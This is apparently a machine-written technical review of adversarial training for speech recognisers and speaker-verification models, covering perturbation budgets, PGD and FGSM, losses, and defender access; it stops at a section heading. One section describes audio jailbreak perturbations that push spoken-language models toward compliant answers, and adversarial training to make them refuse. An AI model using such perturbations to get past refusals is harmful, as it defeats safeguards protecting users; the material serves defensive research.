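# Adversarial training for speech and speaker models: the access it needs and whether it protects against changes to prosody and other speech attributes

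## Speech models, adversarial examples and speech attributes

Adversarial training is a way of making a machine-learning model harder to fool. A developer alters inputs until the model gets them wrong, trains the model to get them right, and repeats the process as the model learns. In speech, the alteration has almost always been faint noise added to a recording. But a person can also say the same sentence faster, at a higher pitch or in anger, and an attacker can search among those versions for one that a model gets wrong.

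### What speech models output

A digital recording is a long list of numbers, or samples, often 16,000 for each second of sound. Each sample gives the height of the sound wave at one instant, commonly on a scale from -1 to 1. An automatic speech recogniser turns that list into words. The usual measure of its mistakes is the word error rate (WER), which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Automatic Speech Recognition*, a textbook chapter, define by lining up the output with a correct transcript and counting the fewest word changes that separate the two:

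$$\text{WER} = 100 \times \frac{\text{substitutions} + \text{insertions} + \text{deletions}}{\text{words in the correct transcript}}$$

Suppose someone says "turn the hall lights off" and the recogniser returns "turn the tall light off now". Two words are wrong and one is extra, which makes three errors against five spoken words, so the WER is 60%. Because extra words count as errors, the WER can go far above 100%, as when a recogniser returns a long invented sentence for a two-word command. For Mandarin, researchers usually count characters instead of words and report a character error rate.

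Jurafsky and Martin give rough word error rates (WER) from around 2023–24 of 1.4% for clearly read English audiobooks, 11% for phone calls between family members and 25.5% for dinner parties recorded by distant microphones. A WER of 25% is therefore a serious failure on audiobooks but ordinary at a noisy dinner party, even without an attack. WER also gives every word the same weight, so dropping "not" from a twenty-word sentence adds only 5 points, however much that changes the meaning. This matters more for targeted attacks, which aim to produce a particular sentence the attacker chose, than for untargeted attacks, which aim only to make the transcript wrong. For targeted attacks, researchers usually report how often the system transcribed the chosen sentence.

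A speaker recognition system identifies who is talking. Banks use such systems to check customers' identities by voice, and smart-home devices use them to control access. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes the typical design. Developers first train a network on recordings from thousands of people. Each user then enrols by speaking, and the network turns the user's voice into a fixed-length list of numbers, called an embedding, which the system stores. When a new recording arrives, the system computes its embedding and scores its similarity to each stored one.

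What happens to the scores depends on the task. In close-set identification the system picks the enrolled speaker with the highest score, and it must pick someone. In open-set identification it may also reject the voice. *AS2T* (2022), a paper on attacking such systems, writes the rule for a group $G$ of enrolled speakers, with $S_i(x)$ the score of recording $x$ for speaker $i$ and $\theta$ a threshold fixed in advance:

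$$D(x) = \begin{cases} \arg\max_{i \in G} S_i(x) & \text{if } \max_{i \in G} S_i(x) \geq \theta \\ \text{imposter} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A speaker verification system accepts or rejects the claim that the person talking is one particular enrolled speaker. It accepts the claim if a score is above a threshold, so an attacker who wants to pass as that speaker has to raise only that score above the threshold. The system can wrongly accept a different person or wrongly reject the enrolled speaker, and raising the threshold makes the first error less common and the second more common. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where both errors are equally frequent, and lower is better.

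Chen and colleagues separate close-set identification with enrolment from a version without it, in which the network chooses directly among the people in its training data. This second version makes experiments simple because the network is an ordinary classifier, much like one that sorts images into categories. Real products seldom work that way, since their customers were not in the training data.

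A speech recogniser should output the same words whoever speaks them, whereas a speaker model should identify the same person whatever they say. Completely disguising a voice while keeping the words clear is therefore a fair test of a recogniser but not of a speaker model, because a human listener could no longer identify the speaker either.

### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model errs while a person still hears the original words or the original speaker. The speech literature mostly works with a narrower formula. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems*, a survey, write it for a recording $x$ with correct answer $y$ and a model $f$:

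$$x' = x + \delta, \qquad f(x') \neq y, \qquad \|\delta\| < \varepsilon$$

Here $\delta$ is the additive perturbation, a second signal that the attacker adds to the recording sample by sample, and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the limit on the size of $\delta$. The formula does not represent human hearing directly. It limits the size of $\delta$ instead, on the assumption that a small enough perturbation does not change a listener's judgement.

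Researchers set the budget in two main ways. One is a cap per sample, which mathematicians know as the max-norm or $L_\infty$ norm: no sample may move by more than, say, 0.002. The other is a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the power of the speech with the power of the perturbation over the recording and expresses the result in decibels:

$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{P_{\text{speech}}}{P_{\text{perturbation}}} = 20 \log_{10} \frac{\text{RMS}_{\text{speech}}}{\text{RMS}_{\text{perturbation}}}$$

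The root-mean-square (RMS) level measures a signal's typical strength and is the square root of the average of its squared samples. A higher signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) means a fainter perturbation.

Converting a cap into an SNR requires knowing how loud the speech is. If the speech has an RMS level of 0.05 and the cap is 0.002, an attacker who changes every sample by the full 0.002 produces a perturbation with an RMS level of 0.002. The ratio of the two levels is 25, which gives an SNR of $20 \log_{10} 25$, or about 28 dB. This is the lowest SNR the cap allows, since smaller changes would raise it. It is also realistic, because the simplest gradient attack, the fast gradient sign method, moves every sample up or down by the full amount.

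The same conversion makes published budgets comparable, even though they vary widely and come in different units. Some papers give caps on the 16-bit scale of ordinary audio files, where samples run from -32,768 to 32,767. *WaveGuard* (2021), a paper on detecting attacks, lists caps of 100 and 400 from earlier work and starts its own attacks at 500, a level it describes as fairly perceptible. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried caps from 0.001 to 0.02 for a standard gradient attack on speech recognition. They discarded settings with automatic speech-quality scores below 2.5 and kept the strongest remaining attack, which had a cap of 0.02.

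| Cap per sample, scale -1 to 1 | Same cap, 16-bit scale | Lowest SNR for speech at RMS 0.05 | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 33 | 34 dB | smallest cap that Liao and colleagues tried |
| 0.002 | 66 | 28 dB | the example above |
| 0.003 | 100 | 24 dB | Carlini and Wagner, as *WaveGuard* reports |
| 0.012 | 400 | 12 dB | Qin and colleagues, as *WaveGuard* reports |
| 0.015 | 500 | 10 dB | starting cap in *WaveGuard* |
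| 0.02 | 655 | 8 dB | cap that Liao and colleagues chose |

The phrase "robust to small perturbations" is unclear without the perturbation size, since the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 20 in amplitude.

The two limits are not interchangeable. A cap takes no account of how loud the speech is. On a quiet recording with an RMS level of 0.01, the same cap of 0.002 allows an SNR as low as 14 dB, and in a pause between words there is no speech to cover the noise. An SNR limit adjusts to loudness but averages over the whole recording, so it permits a short loud burst if the rest is clean. In *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), an early study of attacks on speech-to-text, Carlini and Wagner instead report the loudness of the perturbation relative to the original, so their decibel figures are negative and a more negative number means a quieter perturbation.

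Even for noise, the budget that caps a perturbation's size is only a rough proxy for what people notice. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) notes that Carlini and Wagner's perturbations were very quiet but people could still hear them. The paper's own attack relies on frequency masking, the effect by which a loud sound hides quieter sounds at nearby frequencies. The attack first finds a perturbation under a cap, then drops the cap and pushes the perturbation below the level at which the speech would hide it. The resulting additive perturbation may be larger in raw size yet harder to hear.

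### Changing how a sentence sounds

Prosody is the melody, rhythm, loudness and timing of speech. The encyclopedia entry *Prosody* (Ferreira, 2026) lists duration, stress and pitch as its core features. In the entry's example, "Whenever I drink wine, I get a headache", a speaker will tend to stretch "wine", let the pitch fall and rise on it, and perhaps pause. Pitch can also distinguish a question from a statement, or make "Are you talking to me?" a sincere question or a threat.

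Prosody belongs to a wider group of properties, called semantic attributes in the attack literature, that can vary while the words stay the same. Examples are pitch, rhythm, rate, emotion and accent. The name comes from work on images, where the attributes included beards, glasses and smiles. It is slightly misleading for speech, because a change of prosody can alter what a sentence means, as Ferreira's example shows. For a recogniser, it matters only that the correct transcript does not change. Yu, Chang and colleagues built an attack from prosody in *SMACK* and set three conditions for using an attribute in this way: nearly all speech must have it, changing it must leave the words (or, for a speaker model, the identity) intact to a human ear, and the result must sound natural. Swapping a word for a synonym fails the second condition because it changes the words.

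Speech attributes can matter even when there is no attacker. Jurafsky and Martin report an error rate of 16.2% on interviews with African American speakers, compared with 11% or less on two sets of telephone conversations. They also say that speech is easier to recognise when the speaker uses the variety the system was trained on. The recordings differ in other ways too, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of dialect alone, but it suggests that a recogniser's accuracy can depend on how people speak as well as on how noisy the line is.

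Adding noise to a recorded sentence changes each sample slightly without changing the timing, whereas saying the sentence faster shifts its sounds in time. Yu and colleagues measured the word "tell" in three recordings of "will you tell me why" and found that it lasted 167 milliseconds in anger, 186 in happiness and 225 in sadness. At 16,000 samples a second, the angry "tell" takes up about 2,670 samples and the sad one 3,600, so one cannot subtract them sample by sample without first deciding how to line them up.

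A pitch change can far exceed any usual perturbation budget even if it keeps the recording's length the same. Suppose a pure tone at 200 Hz with an RMS level of 0.05 is raised by 1%, to 202 Hz, which is about a sixth of a semitone. After a quarter of a second the two tones are exactly out of step, and the difference between them reaches 0.14, seventy times the 0.002 cap. Real speech is more complex than a pure tone, but the same reasoning applies, so a pitch change that sounds slight can still far exceed a per-sample cap.

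The attacks also differ in how much freedom the attacker has. An attacker who adds noise chooses thousands of tiny changes per second of audio. Changing prosody involves far fewer choices, such as how long a syllable lasts or where the pitch rises, and each one alters many samples at once. An attribute-level attack therefore searches a much more restricted set of recordings, most of which are far from the original by the measure used to limit noise.

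### Who has access, and what transfers

Authors use some terms for attacks and defences differently. White-box access means access to a model's parameters and gradients, which measure how small changes would alter the model's error. Black-box access means only being able to send inputs and see outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses both terms to describe what an attacker knows, and "grey-box" for cases in between, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its parameters. Its white-box attacker also knows the training data, which is more than many speech papers assume.

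Yu and colleagues assume that a black-box attacker targeting a speech recogniser sees only the transcript. They assume that one targeting a speaker model gets a confidence score, which shows whether an attempt came closer to success.

Chen and colleagues call an attack adaptive when the attacker knows exactly how the defence works and tries to get around it. They treat this as separate from the attacker's access to the model, which gives four combinations. Non-adaptive attacks alone are a weak test of a defence.

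The defender also needs access to the model, which may differ from the attacker's. Someone who rents a recogniser over the internet has black-box access to it, just as an outside attacker does, while the company that built it has full access. Access to Whisper, OpenAI's recogniser, falls in between. According to Jurafsky and Martin, OpenAI has released the models and the code to run them, but not the training code or the training data. Anyone can therefore compute Whisper's gradients, but no outsider can repeat its training. White-box access makes an attacker harder to defend against, but it also lets a defender use methods that would otherwise be impossible. The term "white-box setting" is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear whose access it describes.

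"Transfer" is similarly ambiguous. An attack transfers when an adversarial example made on one model also fools another. An attacker without access to the target can therefore make an example on a surrogate, a model open to inspection, and try it on the target. A defence transfers when robustness to one kind of attack also holds against another. Lan and colleagues use "transferability" for attacks and "transferable" for defences within a few pages. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), a study of image models, found that robustness to one type of change may fail to carry over to another and can even reduce robustness to it.

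Both senses of transfer can apply in a single experiment. Liao and colleagues made altered speech using only one small Whisper model, then tested it on other recognisers, including some adversarially trained on additive noise. Their method changes internal speech features and uses a model called a vocoder to turn them back into a waveform. If such a recording fools one of the trained recognisers, the attack has transferred to another model, but the defence has not transferred from additive noise to this kind of change.

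Anyone who wants to protect a speech model by adversarial training needs to know what access the training requires and which changes to speech it protects against. The training may require the model's own parameters and gradients, the original training data, or only some substitute for them. The protection may cover only noise of roughly the kind and size used in training, or it may also cover changes in pitch, rhythm or rate.

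## How adversarial training works on speech models

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights until its loss is small on the training data. The loss is a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct answer. In adversarial training, the developer first looks for the change to each recording that raises the loss most within the perturbation budget, and then trains the model on the changed recording. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed this as a single objective. For a training set of $M$ recordings, it becomes:

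$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \; \max_{\delta_i \in \mathcal{S}} \; L(\theta, \, x_i+\delta_i, \, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th recording and $y_i$ is its correct answer, either a transcript or a speaker's identity. The model's weights are $\theta$, the loss is $L$, the perturbation added to $x_i$ is $\delta_i$, and the set of perturbations within the budget is $\mathcal{S}$. For a single recording, the index $i$ can be dropped.

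The inner maximization is an attack that changes $\delta$ to raise the loss while holding the weights fixed. The outer minimization is training, which changes the weights to lower the loss while holding $\delta$ fixed.

If a developer could solve the inner problem exactly and the resulting loss was small enough, no perturbation in $\mathcal{S}$ would fool the model on that recording. Nobody can do this for a large network, so developers use an attack that finds a high loss, though perhaps not the highest one. Mądry and colleagues defend this substitution with an experiment on small image models. They started their attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and it kept ending at similar losses. This makes it less likely, though still possible, that the attack misses a perturbation with a much higher loss. Even an exact solution would cover only the perturbations in $\mathcal{S}$,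 which do not include a faster reading of the same sentence.

### One training iteration

The usual inner attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). The name is confusing, because the attack climbs the loss; it is descent only on the loss with its sign reversed. One iteration of training on speech goes like this:

1. Load a batch of recordings and their transcripts. Set the perturbation to zero, or to random values within the budget.
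2. Run the perturbed recordings through the model and compute the loss against the correct transcripts.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the waveform. For each sample, its sign shows whether a slightly higher value would raise or lower the loss.
4. Move every sample by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
5. Project, which means bringing any sample that has left the budget back to its edge.
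6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the attack has taken $K$ steps.
7. Run the final perturbed recordings through the model, compute the gradient with respect to the weights, and update the weights to lower the loss.

Steps 3 to 5 fit in one line, with $\alpha$ the step size and $\Pi_{\mathcal{S}}$ the projection:

$$\delta_{k+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{S}}\big(\delta_k + \alpha \,\text{sign}(\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta_k, y))\big)$$

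Suppose one sample starts at 0.1000, the cap is 0.002, the step is 0.0005, and the gradient points upward for the first six steps. Four steps take the sample to 0.1020, the highest value the cap allows. The fifth and sixth steps each take it to 0.1025, and projection returns it to 0.1020 both times. Without projection, six steps would have taken it to 0.1030. If the gradient changes sign at the seventh step, the sample moves down to 0.1015. Attacks on speech also need a second limit, because a waveform has a maximum amplitude. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026) describes a PGD attack that clips the perturbation to the cap and then clips the whole waveform to the range from -1 to 1.

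Using only the sign of the gradient moves every sample by the same amount, however steep the loss is there, which makes the step size easier to choose. Developers usually let the steps add up to more than the cap. Pal, Jati and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Defense for Deep Speaker Recognition Using Hybrid Adversarial Training*, used a cap of 0.002 and ten steps, each a fifth of the cap, which is just enough to move a sample from one end of the allowed range to the other.

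Step 7 does not account for how the worst perturbation may change when the weights change. Danskin's theorem justifies this omission if the function is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues concede that neither condition holds for real networks, but the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily when they trained this way.

The training loop has to make new adversarial examples each time, because the old ones were computed for weights that have since changed. (A defender can also take the gradients from another model.) Random noise of the same size is a poor substitute, because random changes point in no particular direction and their effects on the output mostly cancel. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a network to read handwritten digits and attacked it with a single gradient step. It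 misread 89.4% of the altered digits after ordinary training and 17.9% after adversarial training. Networks trained on digits with random noise added misread 86% to 90%.

Many developers also keep unaltered recordings in the outer step so that the model does not lose accuracy on ordinary speech. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the losses on clean and adversarial inputs, as did Pal and colleagues.

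### Why one attack step may not be enough

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of the full size:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

The method assumes that networks behave almost linearly over short distances. In a purely linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, changing each input by at most $\varepsilon$ can shift the output by up to $\varepsilon m n$, because the small changes can all push it in the same direction. For one second of audio, or 16,000 samples, a cap of 0.002 allows a shift of $32m$. Changing only one typical sample would require a change of 32 to have the same effect, but samples run from -1 to 1.

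For a linear model, one step finds the worst perturbation exactly. A neural network's loss curves, so the slope at the original recording may poorly predict the loss at the edge of the budget. Training can make this prediction worse. The outer step lowers the loss only at the point that FGSM picks, and a network can do this by bending its loss surface near the recording so that the slope there points to a perturbation that barely raises the loss. Researchers call this gradient masking. PGD can still find a perturbation with a high loss because it recomputes the slope after every small step. In *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020), FGSM and PGD reached similar losses early in training on images, but a large gap opened later.

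Adversarial training with a single-step attack can leave a model with no robustness to a multi-step attack. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained an image classifier with FGSM, starting each attack from a zero perturbation. It classified 85% of clean images correctly but 0% under a 50-step PGD attack. Starting from a random perturbation instead raised accuracy under PGD to 44%, compared with 51% for a network they trained with seven-step PGD. Even with the random start, accuracy under PGD fell to 0% again when they made the single step twice as long as the perturbation cap.

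This failure, known as catastrophic overfitting, can happen suddenly. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded an image model whose accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one pass through the training data. The model still resisted FGSM, and its accuracy on clean images rose, so a developer who tests only against the training attack will miss the collapse. Pan argues that the weights drift in a direction that barely affects the training loss, so training doesn't correct them. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) instead attributes the failure to the network overfitting to a trigger in the perturbation, much as a model with a planted backdoor does.

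Single-step training can still work well if the developer guards against this. In *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), one of the better single-step methods kept 50.1% accuracy against a standard set of strong attacks, compared with 50.5% for PGD training with averaged weights. The single-step method took 2,937 seconds and the PGD method took 7,027. Pan and Yao saved the version of each model that did best against PGD during training, so a late collapse did not count against a method.

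All of this evidence comes from images. For speech, Pal and colleagues report that a speaker model they trained with FGSM was right 57% of the time under FGSM attacks and 15% under ten-step PGD attacks. The gap is in the same direction as in the image results, but the cause may not be the same, since this model did not resist even FGSM well.

### Losses for transcripts

A speech recogniser produces a whole sentence of unpredictable length, whereas an image classifier makes one choice per image. Word error rate (WER) can't guide the inner attack because it changes only when a word in the output changes, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attack instead raises the loss that developers already use for training, which for most current recognisers is one of two kinds.

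The first is connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which models such as wav2vec2 use. The model divides the recording into short frames and, for each frame, gives a probability to every character and to a "blank". A path is one choice per frame. To turn a path into text, the decoder merges repeated characters and then deletes the blanks. Many paths give the same text, and CTC adds up their probabilities:

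$$L_{\text{CTC}} = -\log \sum_{\pi \in \mathcal{B}^{-1}(y)} \; \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(\pi_t \mid x)$$

Here $T$ is the number of frames, $\pi_t$ is the symbol at frame $t$ in path $\pi$, and $\mathcal{B}^{-1}(y)$ is the set of paths that collapse to the transcript $y$. For example, suppose a two-frame recording has the transcript "a", and the model gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and the blank 0.4 in each frame. Three paths collapse to the transcript: "a" twice, "a" then blank, and blank then "a". Their probabilities are 0.36, 0.24 and 0.24, which total 0.84, so the loss is 0.17. If an attack lowers the probability of "a" to 0.3 in both frames and raises the blank to 0.7, the total falls to 0.51 and the loss rises to 0.67. The attack doesn't require labels for which frame contains which sound, because the loss sums over all the paths that collapse to the transcript.

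The second is token-by-token cross-entropy, which Whisper uses. A decoder writes the transcript one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the loss adds up how unlikely it found each correct token $y_l$, given the recording and the tokens before it:

$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\sum_{l=1}^{N} \log p(y_l \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{l-1}, x)$$

The decoder usually receives the correct earlier tokens during training, but in use it receives its own output. One early mistake can therefore cause errors in the rest of the sentence and do more harm than the training loss reflects.

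Kürzinger, Chavez Rosas and colleagues (2020), in *Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition*, suspected that an attack is less effective when it is spread over the whole sentence at once, so they computed gradients for windows of a few tokens, scaled them to equal size and added them. Their recogniser had both a CTC part and a decoder, so they could also mix in a perturbation from the CTC loss.

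They also guarded against label leaking, in which a perturbation depends so predictably on the correct answer that the model learns to infer the answer from the perturbation. Their inner attack used the recogniser's own transcript of the clean recording as its reference, rather than the correct transcript.

### Length, loudness and acoustic features

The attack has to process the whole recording, so each step takes more computation when the recording is longer. The PGD attack in *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), for example, passes the complete waveform through the recogniser at each of its 40 steps.

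They also vary in loudness. Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, deal with this by computing a separate cap for each recording from a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR):

$$\varepsilon(x) = \sqrt{\frac{P(x)}{10^{\text{SNR}/10}}}$$

$P(x)$ is the average power of the recording. They trained at 22 dB, which gives a cap of about 0.004 for speech at an RMS level of 0.05 and about 0.0008 for a quiet recording at 0.01. They tested at 27 dB, where the caps are a little over half as large. They reasoned that training examples need not be imperceptible, and that a larger cap makes up for a short attack of ten steps.

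Most speech models don't work on the raw waveform. A feature extractor first converts it, often into a log-Mel spectrogram, which records the energy in a set of frequency bands over successive short frames. The attack needs a gradient for the waveform, so it has to pass back through this conversion. If $F$ is the feature extractor, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x L = \left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_F L$$

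This works if every operation in $F$ has a usable derivative, so Pal and colleagues built their extractor as a fixed, differentiable first layer of the speaker model.

Some earlier work avoided the problem by perturbing the features themselves. Sun, Yeh and colleagues (2018) did this with FGSM in *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition*. Each frame in their training data had its own phonetic label, so they could treat recognition as frame-by-frame classification and needed no sequence loss. (They called the method data augmentation and used "adversarial training" to mean learning features that do not depend on recording conditions.) Kürzinger and colleagues also perturbed features. Converting audio to features loses information, so an altered set of features may not correspond to any sound that an attacker could play. Both papers used perturbation budgets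 of up to 0.3, but these are in feature units and are not comparable with a cap of 0.002 on a waveform.

### Losses for speaker models

A speaker model that chooses among the people in its training data is a classifier, so the inner attack can raise its cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right person. Pal and colleagues added two terms to the loss that the attack raises. One is a margin loss, which pushes the score of the most similar wrong speaker above that of the right one. The other, feature scattering, compares the model's outputs for a whole batch of clean recordings with those for the perturbed batch and pushes the two sets apart. Feature scattering needs no speaker labels, which avoids label leaking. They updated the weights using only cross-entropy on clean and perturbed recordings, so the inner and outer steps use different losses, whereas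 the original objective uses the same loss for both.

Speaker verification requires two recordings. The PGD attack in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) takes an enrolment recording from one person and a test recording from another, and alters the test recording until the system accepts it. A natural way to do this is to raise the similarity between the two recordings' embeddings. To make the system reject an enrolled speaker, an attacker would lower that similarity instead.

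### Training a spoken-language model to refuse

A spoken-language model takes a question as speech and answers it in text. Its developers want it to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can add a perturbation to a spoken request to make it comply. There is no single correct answer here, as there is with a transcript, so the loss needs a different target. Alexos, Peri and colleagues (2025), in *Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats*, gave each harmful request $x$ two written answers: an affirmative one, $y_{\text{aff}}$, which begins with something like "Sure", and a refusal, $y_{\text{ref}}$. The inner attack pulls the model towards the affirmative answer:

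$$\delta_{k+1} = \delta_k - \alpha \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta_k, y_{\text{aff}})\big)$$

The sign is now a minus because the attack lowers the loss for the answer the attacker wants. The outer step then trains the model to answer the perturbed request with $y_{\text{ref}}$.

A model that practised only refusals might begin to refuse harmless questions. Alexos and colleagues therefore alternated. In one epoch, a full pass through a data set, the model learned to refuse perturbed harmful requests. In the next, it learned to answer ordinary questions, with no attack. (Their printed algorithm, with the setting they report, would make every epoch adversarial, but their text clearly describes one of each in turn.)

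The alternation also reduces computation. The harmful requests totaled 4 hours of speech, and the largest set of ordinary questions totaled 150 hours. An adversarial epoch has 50 attack steps and one weight update, so it processes the equivalent of about 204 hours of audio. Attacking the 150 hours of ordinary questions in the same way would have meant processing the equivalent of 7,650 hours.

Unusually, they left out the projection, so no cap limited the perturbation. They justify this by reporting SNRs above 50 dB, which would make the perturbation very faint. That seems inconsistent with their step size of 0.001. On speech at an RMS level of 0.05, with samples between -1 and 1, a single step brings the SNR down to 34 dB. Perhaps their recordings were on a different scale. Either way, their perturbation budget isn't directly comparable to the caps in other papers.

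### What the inner attack costs

Each attack step needs a forward pass through the model to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient for the waveform. The steps must run in sequence because each starts from the previous step's result. An attack of $K$ steps therefore adds $K$ forward and backward passes to the one pair that ordinary training needs. Wong and colleagues estimate that this slows training by roughly a factor of $K$, and that an epoch of FGSM training takes about as long as two ordinary epochs.

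Adversarial training can take somewhat less time than the number of attack steps suggests. Nafez and colleagues trained on about 30 hours of Polish speech with a single graphics card and ten attack steps. Each epoch took about seven times as long as in ordinary training, rising from 0.42 to 2.91 hours for Whisper-Medium and from 0.14 to 1.00 hours for wav2vec2. One likely reason is that an attack step can skip computing gradients for the weights, which is a large part of an ordinary backward pass. Memory use rose by about a tenth or less, since each step can reuse the memory from the one before. An inner attack that changed prosody instead of adding noise would also have to generate the altered speech at each step.

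Developers have found ways to reduce the computation that adversarial training needs. "Free" adversarial training, which Wong and colleagues compare with their own method, computes the gradients for the perturbation and the weights in the same backward pass. It repeats each batch several times and cuts the number of epochs to match. Kürzinger and colleagues trained normally for five epochs, then added adversarial examples to a batch with a probability of 5% in the next five. This takes little more computation than ordinary training, but the model trains on few adversarial examples.

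## The access a defender needs

Adversarial training requires white-box access to the model, which covers four things. First, the inner attack requires the gradient of the loss with respect to the recording. To compute it, a defender has to run the model backwards as well as forwards, which in practice requires a copy of its parameters. Second, the defender needs permission to change the weights, which a company may lack even if it holds a copy, for instance because other products depend on the same model. Third, both the attack and the weight updates require recordings labelled with correct transcripts or speaker identities. Fourth, the defender needs computing power for the extra passes through the model.

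| | Owner who trained the model | Firm fine-tuning a public model | Customer of a paid service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients for the input | yes | yes, for the public model and its own version | no |
| Permission to change weights | yes | yes, in its own copy | no |
| Labelled data | the original training data | its own recordings, perhaps tens of hours | its own recordings, if any |
| Computing power | enough to train the model | perhaps a single graphics card | of little use without gradients |

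A firm that fine-tunes Whisper can't repeat the original training, so it has to add any robustness during fine-tuning. A customer of a paid service could estimate gradients by sending many slightly altered recordings and comparing the scores that come back. The customer might use those estimates to train a filter to put in front of the service, but could not change the service itself. Model owners may also have checkpoints saved during training, which can help detect attacks. An inner attack on prosody would also need gradients to pass through the software that alters the speech, a requirement that no column lists.

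A defender needs this access even if no attacker has it, because the defender runs the inner attack. Nafez and colleagues assumed an attacker who has only the public model and sends no recordings to the firm's private, fine-tuned version. Perturbations made on the public model raised the average word error rate (WER) of the fine-tuned models from 16.4% to 92.6%. Fine-tuning two models on 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary speech instead of 30 lowered WER under attack by only 4 to 5 points, to about 82%.

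Speaker models can also be attacked without access to their weights. In *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked a verification system using only its scores, and the system accepted the wrong person in 76.6% of attempts. Keeping the weights secret is therefore a weak defence on its own.

### Leaving the recogniser's weights alone

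In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning*, Joshi, Kataria and colleagues (2022) tested whether a defender could protect a recogniser without changing it. Their recogniser was a Conformer, a network that combines attention with convolution, trained on 960 hours of English audiobooks using the K2 toolkit. They put a denoiser in front of the recogniser. The denoiser is a smaller network that takes in a waveform and tries to return a clean version.

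They first trained the denoiser on its own. They attacked the recogniser in advance, using up to 200 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), and trained the denoiser to turn each altered recording back into the original. This worked against weak attacks. But an attacker who knows about the denoiser can compute gradients through both networks and find a perturbation that still works after denoising. With 500 attack steps and a perturbation cap of 0.01, such an attacker raised WER to 94%, only slightly below the 98% without any defence.

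They then trained the denoiser as part of the whole system. The inner attack took seven PGD steps through the denoiser and recogniser together, and the outer step updated either both networks or only the denoiser. The results below are for attacks capped at 0.01. All defended systems also added faint random noise to the input.

| Defence | WER on clean speech | WER, 7-step PGD | WER, 500-step PGD |
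|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | 63.6% | 97.8% |
| Denoiser trained in advance | 4.6% | 40.6% | 94.1% |
| Adversarially trained recogniser, no denoiser | 5.0% | 40.4% | 68.8% |
| Joint training, both updated | 5.2% | 12.2% | 62.4% |
| Joint training, recogniser frozen | 5.7% | 10.3% | 25.4% |

The version with the frozen recogniser did best under both attacks, although it had the fewest weights to adjust. Joshi and colleagues froze the recogniser partly to protect its accuracy on clean speech, but this version made the most errors on clean speech.

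I would not read the 25.4% as a worst case.

The attacks were targeted, so errors in the real transcript were only a side effect, and an attack aimed at causing those errors might have done more damage. The test also used only 100 recordings. With the noise capped at 0.1, a plainly audible level, WER under the 500-step attack rose to 83% even for the frozen version.

Freezing the recogniser removes the need to change its weights, but not the need for its gradients. If $g$ is the denoiser with weights $\phi$, $f$ the recogniser and $\hat{x} = g(x+\delta, \phi)$ the cleaned recording, the gradient for updating the denoiser is

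$$\nabla_{\phi} L = \left(\frac{\partial \hat{x}}{\partial \phi}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{\hat{x}} L\big(f(\hat{x}), y\big)$$

The last factor is the recogniser's gradient with respect to its input, so the defender has to backpropagate through the recogniser both to attack the system and to train the denoiser. *SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025) avoids weight updates by correcting a spoken-language model's internal activations as it runs, but the defender still needs access to those activations.

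Bai and colleagues trained a similar add-on for speaker verification and then applied it to other models. Their add-on mixes a small amount of noise into each recording. A network chooses part of the noise to suit the recording, and the rest is random. They trained that network through a frozen speaker model, ECAPA-TDNN, to keep the processed recording's embedding close to that of the clean original.

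Under a 50-step attack, ECAPA-TDNN had an equal error rate of 69% without the add-on and 4.5% with it. Bai and colleagues then put the same add-on, without retraining it, in front of three other speaker models and made new attacks on each. The equal error rates were 2.9%, 0.7% and 0.7%. A defender may therefore be able to use gradients from one model to protect another. However, these attackers did not know about the add-on, and Bai and colleagues report attacks by informed attackers only for ECAPA-TDNN.

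### Taking the gradients from a public model

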